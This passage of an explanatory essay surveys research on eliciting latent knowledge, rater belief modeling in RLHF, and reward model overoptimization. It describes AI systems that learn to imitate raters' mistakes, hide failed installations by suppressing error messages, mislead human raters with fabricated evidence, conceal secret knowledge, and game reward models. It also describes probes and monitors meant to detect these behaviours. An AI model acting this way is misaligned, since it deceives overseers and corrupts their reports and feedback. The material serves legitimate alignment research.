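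Each of these steps lets people label more cases correctly, but the reporter can adapt by simulating better-informed people. The extra labels penalize a reporter that still imitates the less informed raters, but they don't distinguish the direct translator from a reporter that imitates the new raters. Those two will still give different answers about anything the new raters can't understand.

Expanding what raters can understand is still useful. If the SmartVault never finds a plan that depends on something they can't understand, the human simulator will always answer correctly. The argument is about systems that keep learning after their raters, even with help, can no longer follow what they do.

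### An ontology without diamonds

The remaining problem is ontology identification, which here means correctly matching the predictor's variables to the human ones. An AI might represent the world as atoms where people think of solid objects, or predict what a society will do from principles that do not refer to individual people. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messier cases, in which the network's computations do not divide into concepts a person would recognize.

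They don't think people would be helpless. If aliens gave us the program that simulates our universe, finding ourselves in it might take a few years, whereas discovering its laws might have taken tens of thousands. The correct match might be obvious once found. But training a reporter requires a procedure for recognizing the correct match in any model, and nobody has one.

In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues compare their problem with de Blanc's, the first account of ontology identification they know of. They ask for less than earlier writers did, since their translation only has to work in clear cases such as a hacked camera. They also start with a network that learns to predict by gradient descent, rather than an agent whose ontology changes as it learns, and they assume less about whether the network's internals resemble a world model. They consider these mostly differences of framing.

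A more important difference for the gradualist reply is that de Blanc's program had both ontologies as tables, so nobody had to explain what "the right end of the corridor" meant. In the vault, the older ontology is in people's heads, and training can reach it only through their answers. The translation therefore depends on feedback, which leaves out whatever the people giving it fail to notice.

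Christiano and colleagues also explain why de Blanc's method, which matches states by their predictions, would fail in the vault. Suppose the diamond has been stolen and the camera is playing a recording. In the human model, the state that predicts the same video is the one in which the diamond is safe, so the method would match the theft to that state and, in effect, produce a human simulator.

For some questions, it is unclear what an honest translation would be. Suppose an AI attributes flu to viruses, but the people it works for attribute it to miasma, or bad air. Ten guests fall ill after a party. If they caught flu from each other, the AI should probably say there was miasma, because people use the word for whatever causes outbreaks like this. It should not say so if somebody poisoned everyone on the guest list. Christiano and colleagues set such questions aside and would not count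 a strange answer about miasma as a failure. The parent who worries about chills is in much the same position, and would do better to ask whether the child will be ill next week.

### Is honesty easier to learn?

If the labels can't separate the two reporters, other features of training will decide between them. Developers can influence the choice by adding a penalty for complexity, so that training minimizes

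L + λC,

where L measures how badly the reporter does on the labels, C is its complexity, and λ sets how much complexity counts. Since L is the same for both, training should favor whichever has the smaller C.

A good reason to expect the direct translator is that the predictor has already computed what happened, so the translator only has to look up the result and put it into words. The human simulator, by contrast, needs a complete model of how people draw conclusions from a video.

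Christiano and colleagues reply that a model of human reasoning stays the same size however large the predictor becomes, while a translator may have to grow with the predictor. Suppose the model of human reasoning takes a million numbers to specify. A preference for simplicity would then favor a translator that takes 100,000, but not one that takes ten million because it has to read a much larger predictor. The human simulator may also take fewer numbers to specify than this suggests, because a predictor that has learned to predict people already contains a model of them, which a reporter might reuse. This seems especially relevant to language models.

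Christiano and colleagues consider penalizing the reporter for slow answers more promising, because imitating human reasoning can take a lot of computation, while the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. But they found a case where the penalty might favor the wrong reporter. A robber first makes the camera show a safe diamond, and will steal the real one only if nobody could notice. At this stage, it is clear that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether it will be stolen. A reporter that stops here to save time will answer that the diamond is safe.

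In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and Xu worked, offered prizes for better ideas. Its *ELK prize results* reports that people sent in 197 proposals and 32 won prizes. One winner, Sam Marks, considered a robber who blocks the camera with a screen showing a film of the diamond. Each time the robber tries, the screen goes up in half the time it took before, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames and the video shows nothing unusual. The direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, because nearly the same thing happened in both. The human simulator switches from "stolen" on the ninth to "safe" on the tenth. Training could therefore penalize reporters whose answers jump when the world has barely changed.

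The difficulty is measuring how much the world has changed. The natural approach is to compare the predictor's internal states, but small differences between them may correspond to large differences in the world. If the states work like a list of sentences, adding "not" to one sentence barely changes the list but greatly changes what it describes. The Alignment Research Center had similar counterexamples to all the main families of proposals.

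A counterexample shows that a method could fail, which is much weaker than showing that it will. Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can think of any plausible case that defeats it, because they want one that keeps working however capable the system becomes. This is a reasonable way to look for a guarantee, but it provides little evidence about what real networks are likely to learn. Christiano gave perhaps a 50 percent chance that a solution meeting this standard exists.

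Another hope is that the two ontologies will not differ much, as the natural abstractions hypothesis that Turner relied on suggests. If the predictor has a concept of a diamond much like ours, the translator can be short, however large the rest of the predictor is. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible but think people know too little about how networks work to count on it.

But sharing concepts would not be enough to break the tie. "What a person would believe" is also a natural concept, and a very useful one for a network that predicts people. The network might have one concept for a diamond in the room and another for a person who thinks there is a diamond in the room, and the trainers' labels would fit both. Christiano and colleagues raise this worry even for the simple case where one unit seems to represent the diamond, though they think researchers might rule it out by checking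 how that unit relates to others.

The objection that the network will also have concepts people lack is weaker, because the reporter only has to translate into concepts people do have. If "diamond" and "stolen" have clear counterparts in the network, an honest answer about the vault may be easy to find, even if much of the network stays mysterious.

### Models that give Bob the wrong answer

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether a simple reporter could learn to report the truth from labels on easy questions. They trained language models on 12 sets of questions with two possible answers, teaching them to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob." In arithmetic, for example, the models learned to accept a sum for Bob only if its first digit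 was one too high.

The reporter was a linear probe, which gives each statement a score

s = w·h + b,

where h is the list of numbers that represents the statement in one layer of the network. Training chooses the weights w and the constant b so that true statements score higher than false ones. Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. As in the vault, the training labels fit more than one reporter. Alice's answers are true, so a probe could do equally well by detecting what is true or by detecting what the model is about to answer.

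The probes mostly detected the truth. Mallen and colleagues measured the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. A probe that had learned Bob's answers managed 0.53 on his hard questions, and a probe with correct labels managed 0.87 on Alice's. The best method that had seen only Alice's easy questions scored 0.79 on Bob's hard ones. It therefore recovered

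(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.76

of the gap, or 75 percent before rounding. Without the step up in difficulty, the figure was 89 percent. Results varied a lot by subject. On the hard questions, the same method recovered 92 percent of the gap for whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, but only 40 percent for school-style science.

When Mallen and colleagues trained a probe on Bob's questions with the correct answers, it recovered 98 percent of the gap. The network therefore still represented almost all of the missing knowledge in a form that a very simple probe could read, but a probe trained on labels for easy questions did not recover all of it.

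Probes on the middle layers usually followed the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Doing without labels did not help. One label-free method looks for a direction in the network along which a statement and its negation get opposite scores. It recovered 54 percent of the gap when it used Alice's easy questions, but only 15 percent when it used all the questions, including those for which people would have no reliable labels.

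A monitor that only had to raise an alarm did better. Mallen and colleagues recorded the probes' normal outputs on Alice's easy questions and flagged any large departure from them. The best version ranked one of Bob's hard questions as more unusual than one of Alice's about 95 percent of the time, without having seen any false answers in advance. In the vault, a monitor like this might alert the owners to a problem with a plan, even if it couldn't identify the problem.

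These results support the hope that honest reporting is easy to learn, but the test was easier than the vault problem. The probe's labels were the actual answers rather than what people believed, so the experiment did not set the truth against a human misconception found throughout the training data. Mallen and colleagues also explain that they could not use questions that defeat human experts, because they needed correct answers to grade the probes and tell whether the experiment had worked.

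### Knowledge that a model conceals

Later experiments used models that hide something specific. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe a secret word without saying it. The word did not appear in the training data or the prompt, so the model had to infer it. The researchers could recover the word both from what the model wrote and from its internals.

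Cywiński and Ryd then worked with a larger group on models that use a piece of knowledge but deny having it. One model, for example, wrote replies suited to a female user while denying that it knew the user's gender. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) reports that the experimenters got the best results without looking inside the models. They wrote the first few words of a reply and let the model continue, and it often revealed the secret. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to question a model, although the experimenters had chosen the hidden facts and could easily understand them.

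Other researchers train networks to describe a model's internal activity in words. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites two such systems, LatentQA and Activation Oracles, but instead trains a second personality inside the model to reveal what the model knows. All of these are reporters in Christiano's sense. If their training answers come from people, an honest description and one that merely sounds right to people may again get the same score.

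*MechELK* (2026) combines several techniques for finding knowledge inside a model, checking that it is real and bringing it out. It reports success in 78.3 percent of cases in which the model's answer was wrong or evasive. This figure doesn't measure how much of the model's knowledge was recovered, and somebody had to know the right answers to tell which of the model's answers were wrong.

### Reading the words a model might say

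In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which describes a way to read some of a model's intermediate thoughts without asking people which statements are true. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, looks for concepts that the model is ready to put into words. They measured how a small change in one layer's activity, h, affects activity in the final layer, either at the same point in the text or later, and averaged the effect over a thousand prompts:

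J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h.

Multiplying a layer's activity by J estimates what that layer contributes to the final layer. Decoding this estimate the way the model normally decodes its final layer gives a ranked list of words. The lens is trained without human labels, so it can't learn a rater's mistakes from its training. But it finds what the model is disposed to say, and a model trained on human writing may be disposed to say what a person would believe.

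Some of the words on these lists clearly take part in the model's reasoning. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes a sentence about how many legs "the animal that spins webs" has, "spider" appears in the middle layers even though it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar problems, such replacements produced the expected new answer 70 percent of the time. The lens also showed "secretly" and "trick" inside a model that had learned to write malicious code, the sort of warning the vault's owners would want.

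The patterns that the lens can read made up at most 10 percent of the variation in a layer's activity, and typically 6 to 7 percent for the internal representation of a single concept. This readable part is small, but it has most of the influence over what the model reports. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of something, then swapped only the readable part of that concept for another's. The new concept reached the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped the much larger remainder. The 6 to 7 percent figure therefore shouldn't be read as the share of the model's knowledge that the lens recovers.

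Nobody can say what share of a model's knowledge any of these methods recovers, because nobody has a list of everything the model knows. The best-supported figures come from Mallen and colleagues, who recovered three quarters to nine tenths of a measured gap on questions with known answers.

The lens can also miss knowledge that the model is using. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a text with fixed-width lines, it tracks how many characters each line contains so that it can break the next one in the right place. No numbers appear in the lens while the model does this, and changing the lens's patterns for numbers does not affect where the line breaks. Numbers do appear if someone asks for the line's length. In one example the model answered 46, and after the researchers replaced the patterns for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties, it answered 65.

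A system guarding the vault might likewise handle camera tampering as routine processing that does not show up in the lens until somebody asks about it. The basic lens also reads only concepts that the model's vocabulary can express as a single unit, usually a short word or part of one, though Gurnee and colleagues have extensions for longer phrases. It has no entry for a concept that people have never named. The owners might not need one, since "fake" and "stolen" would be enough for them to reject the plan, but those words would have to appear in the lens whenever the system was relying on the facts they describe.

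## Feedback from raters who misread what happened

The vault is imaginary, but raters were fooled in a similar way in a real experiment. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray described a way to train simulated robots without writing down a goal. A person watches two short clips of a robot and picks the one that comes closer to what they want. A reward model learns from these choices, and the person then compares more clips where the model's predictions are least certain. This worked well for movements that people can judge by eye. One robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour.

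Wentworth's robot hand example comes from the same work. The hand was supposed to grasp objects, but it learned to place itself between the camera and the object, and the raters rewarded this fake grasp.

These raters knew what grasping is, but they couldn't judge depth in a flat picture. When they compared the fake with a real grasp that looked the same, they had no reason to prefer either. If they compared it with a genuine attempt that missed, they would prefer the fake. According to the update formula for the diamond agent, training on scores that favor the fake makes it more likely.

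The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. They could do this because they had noticed the trick and understood what the raters were missing.

### Working back from what the rater believed

A rater who rewards a robot for merely placing its hand in front of an object wants the robot to grasp the object and thinks it did. Someone who knew what the rater believed had happened could still learn from the rating what the rater wants. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) turns this idea into a mathematical theory.

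They describe each trajectory, the full course of what happens in a run, by the features a person cares about. Each feature has a strength in that trajectory and a weight, which is how much the person values it. The true value of a trajectory is

V = Σ wᵢfᵢ,

where fᵢ is the strength of feature i and wᵢ is its weight. The person's feedback depends on the strengths they believe are present, bᵢ:

F = Σ wᵢbᵢ.

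The weights are the same in both formulas because the person is wrong only about what happened. For the robot hand, suppose the only feature is "object grasped", with a weight of 1. The fake has a true strength of 0 and a believed strength of 1, so its value is 0 and its score is 1. Ordinary training would assign the fake a value of 1. Training with a correct belief model, which specifies both the true and the believed strengths, would assign grasping a value of 1 and the fake a value of 0.

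Now suppose the robot has to grasp a ball on a table, and the features are "ball grasped" and "table damaged". The true weights are (1, −5), but the raters watch from an angle that hides the damage.

| What the robot does | True strengths | True value | Believed strengths | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasps the ball gently | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Grasps the ball and damages the table | (1, 1) | −4 | (1, 0) | 1 |
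| Misses the ball and damages the table | (0, 1) | −5 | (0, 0) | 0 |

The scores show that grasping is worth 1, but every pair of weights (1, c) fits them equally well, where c is the weight on damage, so the raters might hate damage, enjoy it or not care. The raw scores do not distinguish the gentle grasp from the damaging one. If rough grasps succeed more often, training on those scores will make the robot rougher.

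Lang and Forré call a value function feedback-compatible if it would have produced the same feedback as the true one. The ambiguity is the set of differences between feedback-compatible functions and the true one. Here it contains every multiple of the damage feature, because changing the value placed on damage by any amount leaves all the scores unchanged.

A belief model is complete if any change of weights that leaves all the feedback unchanged also leaves every true value unchanged. Lang and Forré prove (Theorem 2.11) that feedback interpreted with a complete belief model determines the true value of every trajectory, including those the person misreads. The person's beliefs can sometimes be wrong, as long as they vary enough across all the feedback to determine the weights that affect true values.

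One good inspection is enough in the example. Suppose a rater walks over to the table after a run, sees that the robot has both grasped the ball and damaged the table, and gives the run −4. Then

1 + c = −4, so c = −5.

The trainer now knows how much to penalize damage and can apply that penalty to runs where the raters missed it. Just adding the −4 to the raw scores would help much less, because ordinary training would treat it as one bad score for a run that otherwise resembled many good ones.

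The correction also requires the trainer to detect damage in runs that nobody inspects and to know what the inspector believed. If the inspector thought the damage was only half as bad as it was, they would give a rating of 1 − 2.5 = −1.5. A trainer who assumed the inspector had seen all the damage would then conclude that c = −2.5, and would penalize the robot too little for damage from then on.

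An agent trained on raw scores has no reason to make such corrections itself. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves this for agents that learn to answer questions from an evaluator's feedback. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training, and an agent can learn how those mistakes arise, then every robustly capable agent will report what the evaluator would conclude. This extends the human simulator from the vault to evaluators of any kind. A second theorem shows that if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, the agent may still have learned to imitate the evaluator.

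Lang and Forré also need the raters' mistakes to follow a pattern, because a trainer has to model the mistakes to correct for them. The pattern that lets an agent imitate its raters can therefore help a trainer work out what the raters wanted.

### When the log leaves things out

Lang had already studied a version of this problem with another group. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) is about raters who see only part of what an AI system does. In its main example, an assistant installs graphics drivers on a computer and may then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The raters see only a log, and the assistant can hide a failed installation from them by adding a command that suppresses error messages.

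The drivers are worth 1 and CUDA is worth 10. A failed attempt to install CUDA lowers the value by 5, or by 6 if the assistant hides it. If the log shows only the drivers, the assistant either stopped there or tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error. If the raters think these equally likely, they value this log at −2, the average of 1 for stopping and 1 − 6 = −5 for a hidden failure. If installing CUDA succeeds half the time, the assistant's options compare as follows.

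| After installing the drivers, the assistant | True average value | Average value to the raters |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries to install CUDA and logs any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries to install CUDA and suppresses any errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Training on the raters' choices selects the third option, although the second is best. The raters are not especially gullible, since they think a short log has a 50 percent chance of hiding a failure. But they value a short log at −2 on average, which is better than the −4 they assign to a visible failure. Hiding errors would be a disadvantage only if the raters were more than about 83 percent sure that a short log hid a failure.

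Suspicion can also do harm. Suppose that an installation has only a 10 percent chance of success and that the raters are 90 percent sure that a short log hides a failure. The best choice is to stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1. But stopping produces a short log, which the raters would value at −4.4, while they would value an open attempt at its true average of −2.5. The assistant therefore learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because an open attempt shows the raters that it is not hiding a failure.

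Lang and colleagues call the first kind of behavior deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They define both by comparing the trained system with the best possible one. In deceptive inflation, raters overestimate the trained system by more on average than they would the best one, and it looks better to them as a result. In overjustification, they underestimate the trained system by less, but its true value is lower. For example, a student overjustifies by spending a whole weekly meeting proving that they have worked, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

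Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these must occur whenever training prefers a system that is not really the best, provided that the same events always produce the same log. The proof is short. For any system,

apparent value − true value = average overestimate − average underestimate.

The system that training prefers looks better than the best system but is actually worse, so its apparent value minus its actual value is larger than the best system's. Raters must therefore overestimate it more than they do the best system, or underestimate it less.

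This result doesn't require the system to want to deceive anyone. It also doesn't depend on raters making careless choices. Lang and colleagues assume that raters compare logs by their expected value and choose the better one with a probability that rises smoothly with the difference:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × difference)),

where β is how consistently they choose. With enough comparisons, the frequency of each choice reveals the size of each difference, and therefore every value up to a constant that does not affect the ranking. Real people are less orderly. Lang and colleagues regard the assumption as optimistic, and expect practical problems to be at least as bad.

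Lang and colleagues then used a simulated rater to test how much a trainer could gain by taking the raters' beliefs into account. They ran the test in four settings, two with CUDA and two with another package. Ordinary training chose the wrong action in all four. Training that used the correct belief model chose the right action in three, though they attributed one of these successes to luck because their theory did not guarantee it.

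In the fourth setting, the assistant went on hiding errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant has suppressed error messages, so the trainer can learn only the average value of the two kinds of success from the raters' choices. The true values are 11 and 11, but if the raters think both kinds are equally likely, values of 1 for a success without suppression and 21 for a success with it would fit their choices just as well. A trainer who chose the second pair would teach the assistant to suppress errors, even with a perfect model of the raters. In Lang and Forré's terms, the belief model is accurate but incomplete. Showing the raters some of the commands would help, much as inspecting the table did.

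Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, small mistakes in the belief model lead to only small mistakes in the inferred values. How small depends on the case, and the theorem guarantees nothing if the trainer has badly misjudged what the raters believe.

### Where a belief model could come from

The experimenters knew the simulated rater's beliefs because they had chosen them. With real raters, a trainer would have to find out what each person thought had happened in each run. Lang and colleagues point out that people do not form beliefs about every detail of a complicated environment. They suggest modeling only what people expect of the features that matter to them, which the later theory does.

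Raters' beliefs also depend on more than what they see on the screen. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) found in a study with human participants that people's preferences between behaviors change with what they think the agent can do, and that simple interventions could alter these beliefs. For example, a rater might prefer a robot to take a short path along a cliff if they think it is sure-footed, and a longer path if they think it might fall. A trainer who knew what the rater had seen, but not what the rater thought of the robot, could misjudge how much the rater minds falls.

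Lang and Forré therefore propose a method that does not require an exact belief model. It uses a larger model that covers the true one, meaning that whatever weights the person has, some set of weights in the larger model gives the same true values and the same feedback. If the larger model is also complete, a trainer can recover the true values from the feedback without identifying the person's own features.

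One way to get covering is what Lang and Forré call a linear ontology translation, in which each of the raters' features is a weighted sum of features in the larger model. Suppose the larger model represents cracks and dents separately, and what the raters call damage is half the cracking plus half the denting. Their weight of −5 on damage then becomes −2.5 on cracks and −2.5 on dents. The same translation must work for the raters' beliefs. If they think a table is less damaged than it is, the larger model must represent this as a belief in fewer cracks or dents.

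However, a larger model needs more varied feedback. Suppose that each inspected table has equal amounts of cracking and denting. A run with one unit of each and a successful grasp scores −4, so the trainer learns that the weights on cracks and dents add up to −5. They could be −2.5 and −2.5, or −5 and 0. If the robot later starts to dent tables without cracking them, these two pairs of weights give different scores. The raters' own concept of damage would have shown which pair is right, but the trainer no longer assumes that the raters know it.

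Lang and Forré propose building covering models from foundation models, which are large pre-trained networks. Such a network may already have internal features from which one could build most human concepts, and it may be good at predicting what people would think after seeing a particular video or log. The true strengths would come from its representation of what happened, and the believed strengths from its representation of what the rater thinks happened.

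In the vault example, these two kinds of knowledge led to two competing reporters, the direct translator and the human simulator. Lang and Forré's proposal would use both kinds of knowledge. Researchers would use the network's picture of the rater's beliefs to explain the score, and its picture of the world to work out what the score implies. But they would have to know which picture is which. If they mistook the picture of the rater's beliefs for the picture of the world, the believed and true strengths would come out equal, and they would again take every score at face value.

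Lang and Forré did not test this proposal, and nobody else appears to have tested it as a whole. The linear probes on the "quirky" models are somewhat encouraging because they show that a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers can capture a human concept such as truth. But those experiments did not reconstruct a rater's beliefs or use them to correct the rater's feedback.

### Features the rater has never had

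Lang and Forré define value in terms of the person's own features. This is reasonable for the robot hand, because raters who missed the trick already had the concept of grasping. It is also enough in some cases where the system's concepts are new to people. The raters in the orchard, for example, already have the concept of a healthy tree. If they want healthy trees in ten years, and a covering model can represent both that outcome and their mistaken expectations about it, their existing weights count against killing the fungus.

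Suppose, though, that something about a behavior matters in a way that the person's features do not capture. One could write its value as

V* = Σ wᵢfᵢ + un,

where n is the strength of the new feature and u is how much it matters. The raters have no beliefs about n, so it never affects their scores, and every value of u fits the feedback. The weight on damage was also unknown at first, but an inspection could settle it because the rater recognized damage on seeing it. A rater without the concept of n could inspect every run from every angle and still give no evidence about u.

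A large network might contain n among its features. The network could then cover the person's values, but if n varied between runs, the belief model would be incomplete because the feedback would not determine n's weight. The trainer could remove the ambiguity by setting u to zero. The system would then have the person's present values and would not value anything the person cannot yet describe.

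Whether this is a mistake depends on what we want the system to value. If a person's values are just the weights they place on their own features, then u has to be zero until they acquire the concept. But people sometimes learn of something new and conclude that it had mattered all along.

Extinction is an example. Sailors hunted the dodo on Mauritius, and the bird died out in the seventeenth century. Naturalists did not generally accept that a species could die out until after Georges Cuvier argued for it in 1796. A ship's crew might rate two hunting parties, one that brings back the last ten dodos and one that finds the same birds but leaves them alone. If the crew care only about meat and give each bird brought back a weight of 1, the first party scores 10 and the second scores 0.

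The crew counted the birds correctly, so the believed strengths equal the true ones and F = V. Their feedback is accurate by Lang and Forré's definition, and a better belief model would not change it. But by the standards of someone who thinks it terrible to wipe out a species, their feedback is the reverse of what it should be.

Someone could have explained part of the loss in terms the crew understood, by telling them that later ships would find no dodos to eat, and they might have cared about that. But this would give them a reason to save the dodo only until someone found a better supply of meat. No weight on present or future meals can express valuing the survival of the species for its own sake.

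Trainers could try to teach raters the new concept and then ask for fresh ratings. This might work well for extinction, which is easy to explain. But because u had no effect on the old ratings, they would not predict the new ones. The crew might have been horrified, or they might have eaten the birds anyway. The new ratings may also depend on how a teacher explains the concept, and the teacher could be the system whose behavior is being rated.

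Christiano and colleagues hoped that people who stayed safe and free to learn could leave such questions for later, but the dodo went extinct before people answered them.

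## Language models trained on ratings of answers people cannot check

Lang and colleagues worked out how training would exploit raters whose beliefs the researchers had specified. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar effect in real people. Earlier experimenters had produced misleading models by telling them to deceive or by training them on bad behavior. Wen and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) would make a model misleading when nobody intended it to.

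### Three minutes for a story, ten for a program

They trained two models, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, each with about 7 billion weights. Both are small and old by today's standards.

In the first task, the model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) by choosing between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and it argued for its choice. Several people with no time limit had already determined which answer was right. The raters saw the passage, the question and the model's argument, and had three minutes to judge the answer. Most people would need about 15 minutes just to read the passage.

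In the second task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem. A program counted as correct if it passed all the problem's tests. People had written these tests without time pressure, an average of 34 per problem. The raters were students with Python experience. They had ten minutes per program, and could run it and write their own tests.

Wen and colleagues hired 35 people for the first task and 10 for the second, and paid them more for correct judgments. For 250 questions per task, the raters judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which.

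Wen and colleagues used automated grades for training instead of grades from these raters. For the passages, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar answers and arguments and the other on the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For the programs, they had too few ratings to train a reward model, so they imitated a rater. People in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. This score agreed with the raters' judgments almost as well as the raters agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

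| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

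The models' true accuracy barely improved. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

From the first two columns of figures, one can work out where the extra approval went. A rater makes an error by accepting a wrong output or rejecting a correct one. If accuracy stays the same, then

change in wrong outputs accepted = (change in approval + change in error rate) / 2.

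For the programs, this is (14.3 + 14.4) / 2, or about 14. After training, the raters accepted about 14 more wrong programs out of every 100, but did not accept more correct ones. With the general reward model, they accepted about 8 more wrong answers and 1 more correct one. With the other reward model, they accepted 11 more wrong answers and 5 fewer correct ones. By the end, their judgments with that model were less accurate than random guessing.

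The raters' comments help explain how this happened. Before training, the models also made up evidence, but some of it was nonsense. After training, they produced convincing statistics and stuck to one side of the argument. Their wrong programs were also harder to read and had fewer of the obvious mistakes that raters looked for first. One of these programs passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full set. Before training, the model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent of the full set, but its rater caught the mistake. Raters spent slightly longer on the programs from after training and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they were not putting in less effort.

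Wen and colleagues also trained the models on a reward for being correct. Accuracy rose, and the raters' tendency to accept wrong outputs increased much less than with the original rewards. The larger increase therefore probably came from what the original rewards did not measure, rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

### The same experiment with the whole story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the original paper's code. During training, the code cut each passage off after 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88 percent of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model received none of the passage. When the researchers repeated the training, the language model ended up choosing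 the same letter about 98 percent of the time, whatever the question.

They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, but gave the whole passage to both the reward model and the model being trained. This required a newer model, Llama 3.1, which they also asked to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. In the original experiment, it had gone from about 52 to about 50 percent.

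To check whether the new model and prompts explained this improvement, they kept both but shortened the passages again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from having the whole passage. But accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, so the original result may also have depended on the older model or its prompt.

Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that the limited information was part of the design, because real raters can't check everything either. This is true of many raters, but the original paper did not mention the missing text and presented the training as standard practice, so its figures are a poor guide to how often ordinary training makes models misleading. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They did not repeat the study with human raters, or retrain the model with the other reward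 model or on the programming problems. The original code also truncated about a third of the programming problems, a smaller defect that might explain some of the effect.

The gradualist reply is about a system that understands more than its raters, but the model in the passage task usually had less information than its raters did. Neither the model nor its reward model could identify the right answer, so the feedback did not track correctness and could favor a well-written wrong answer over a clumsy correct one. Once the reward model had the passage, its feedback distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and training improved the model's answers.

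Wen and colleagues tested a kind of probe that detects deliberately planted flaws almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance on their trained programming model. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that such a result shows only that a probe trained for one task failed on another. The model may still have had an internal sign of its mistakes that the probe missed.

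### How a reward model goes out of date

A reward model learns from raters' judgments of existing outputs. Training then changes the language model, which starts to produce outputs unlike any the raters saw. The reward model still scores them using whatever patterns fitted the old judgments. If longer answers were usually better in the original comparisons, for example, the reward model may learn to reward length and keep doing so long after the extra words have stopped helping.

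In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how much harm it does to optimize a language model too hard against a reward model. Because human judgments are expensive, they replaced the human raters with a large reward model with 6 billion weights and treated its score, which they called the gold score, as the truth. They used this model to label pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, to predict the labels. They then used each smaller model as a proxy for the gold score and optimized a language model's answers to score highly on it.

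They did this with either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy selects the one it scores highest. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell. Gao and colleagues call this decline overoptimization.

The curves follow simple formulas. Let KL be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the system's probabilities for different answers have moved from where they started, and let d be its square root. The gold score is then

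best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. For best-of-n, the score peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.1, it would reach 2.5 at d = 5 and be back at zero by d = 10. A developer who watched only the proxy score would see steady improvement the whole way.

Before the peak, the feedback is discriminating on average, because changes that raise the proxy score also tend to raise the gold score. After the peak, the feedback is reversed, and changes that raise the proxy score tend to lower the gold score. This happens because the system has moved to a region where the old judgments are a bad guide, even though the raters' views and the reward model are unchanged.

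Changing the system in small steps does not prevent the damage. Stopping early helps, but the developer needs a measure of quality other than the ratings to know when to stop.

### Larger and more recent reward models

As the reward models grew larger, β fell smoothly, so the gold score reached a higher peak. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 they learned almost nothing. A language model with 6 billion weights did not overoptimize more than one with 1.2 billion. This is mildly reassuring about more capable systems, but Gao and colleagues tried only those two sizes. They also warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the trends might not hold for models that could.

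More data brings diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a reward model with 70 billion weights as the source of truth and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best improvement a proxy could deliver grew roughly as

√(min{log M, K}),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on how far the system may move, measured by KL. If K is large and the rule holds exactly, doubling the improvement available from 600 comparisons would take 600⁴, or about 130 billion. A plain logarithm fitted some of the results about equally well, but it also implies that each further gain requires many more comparisons.

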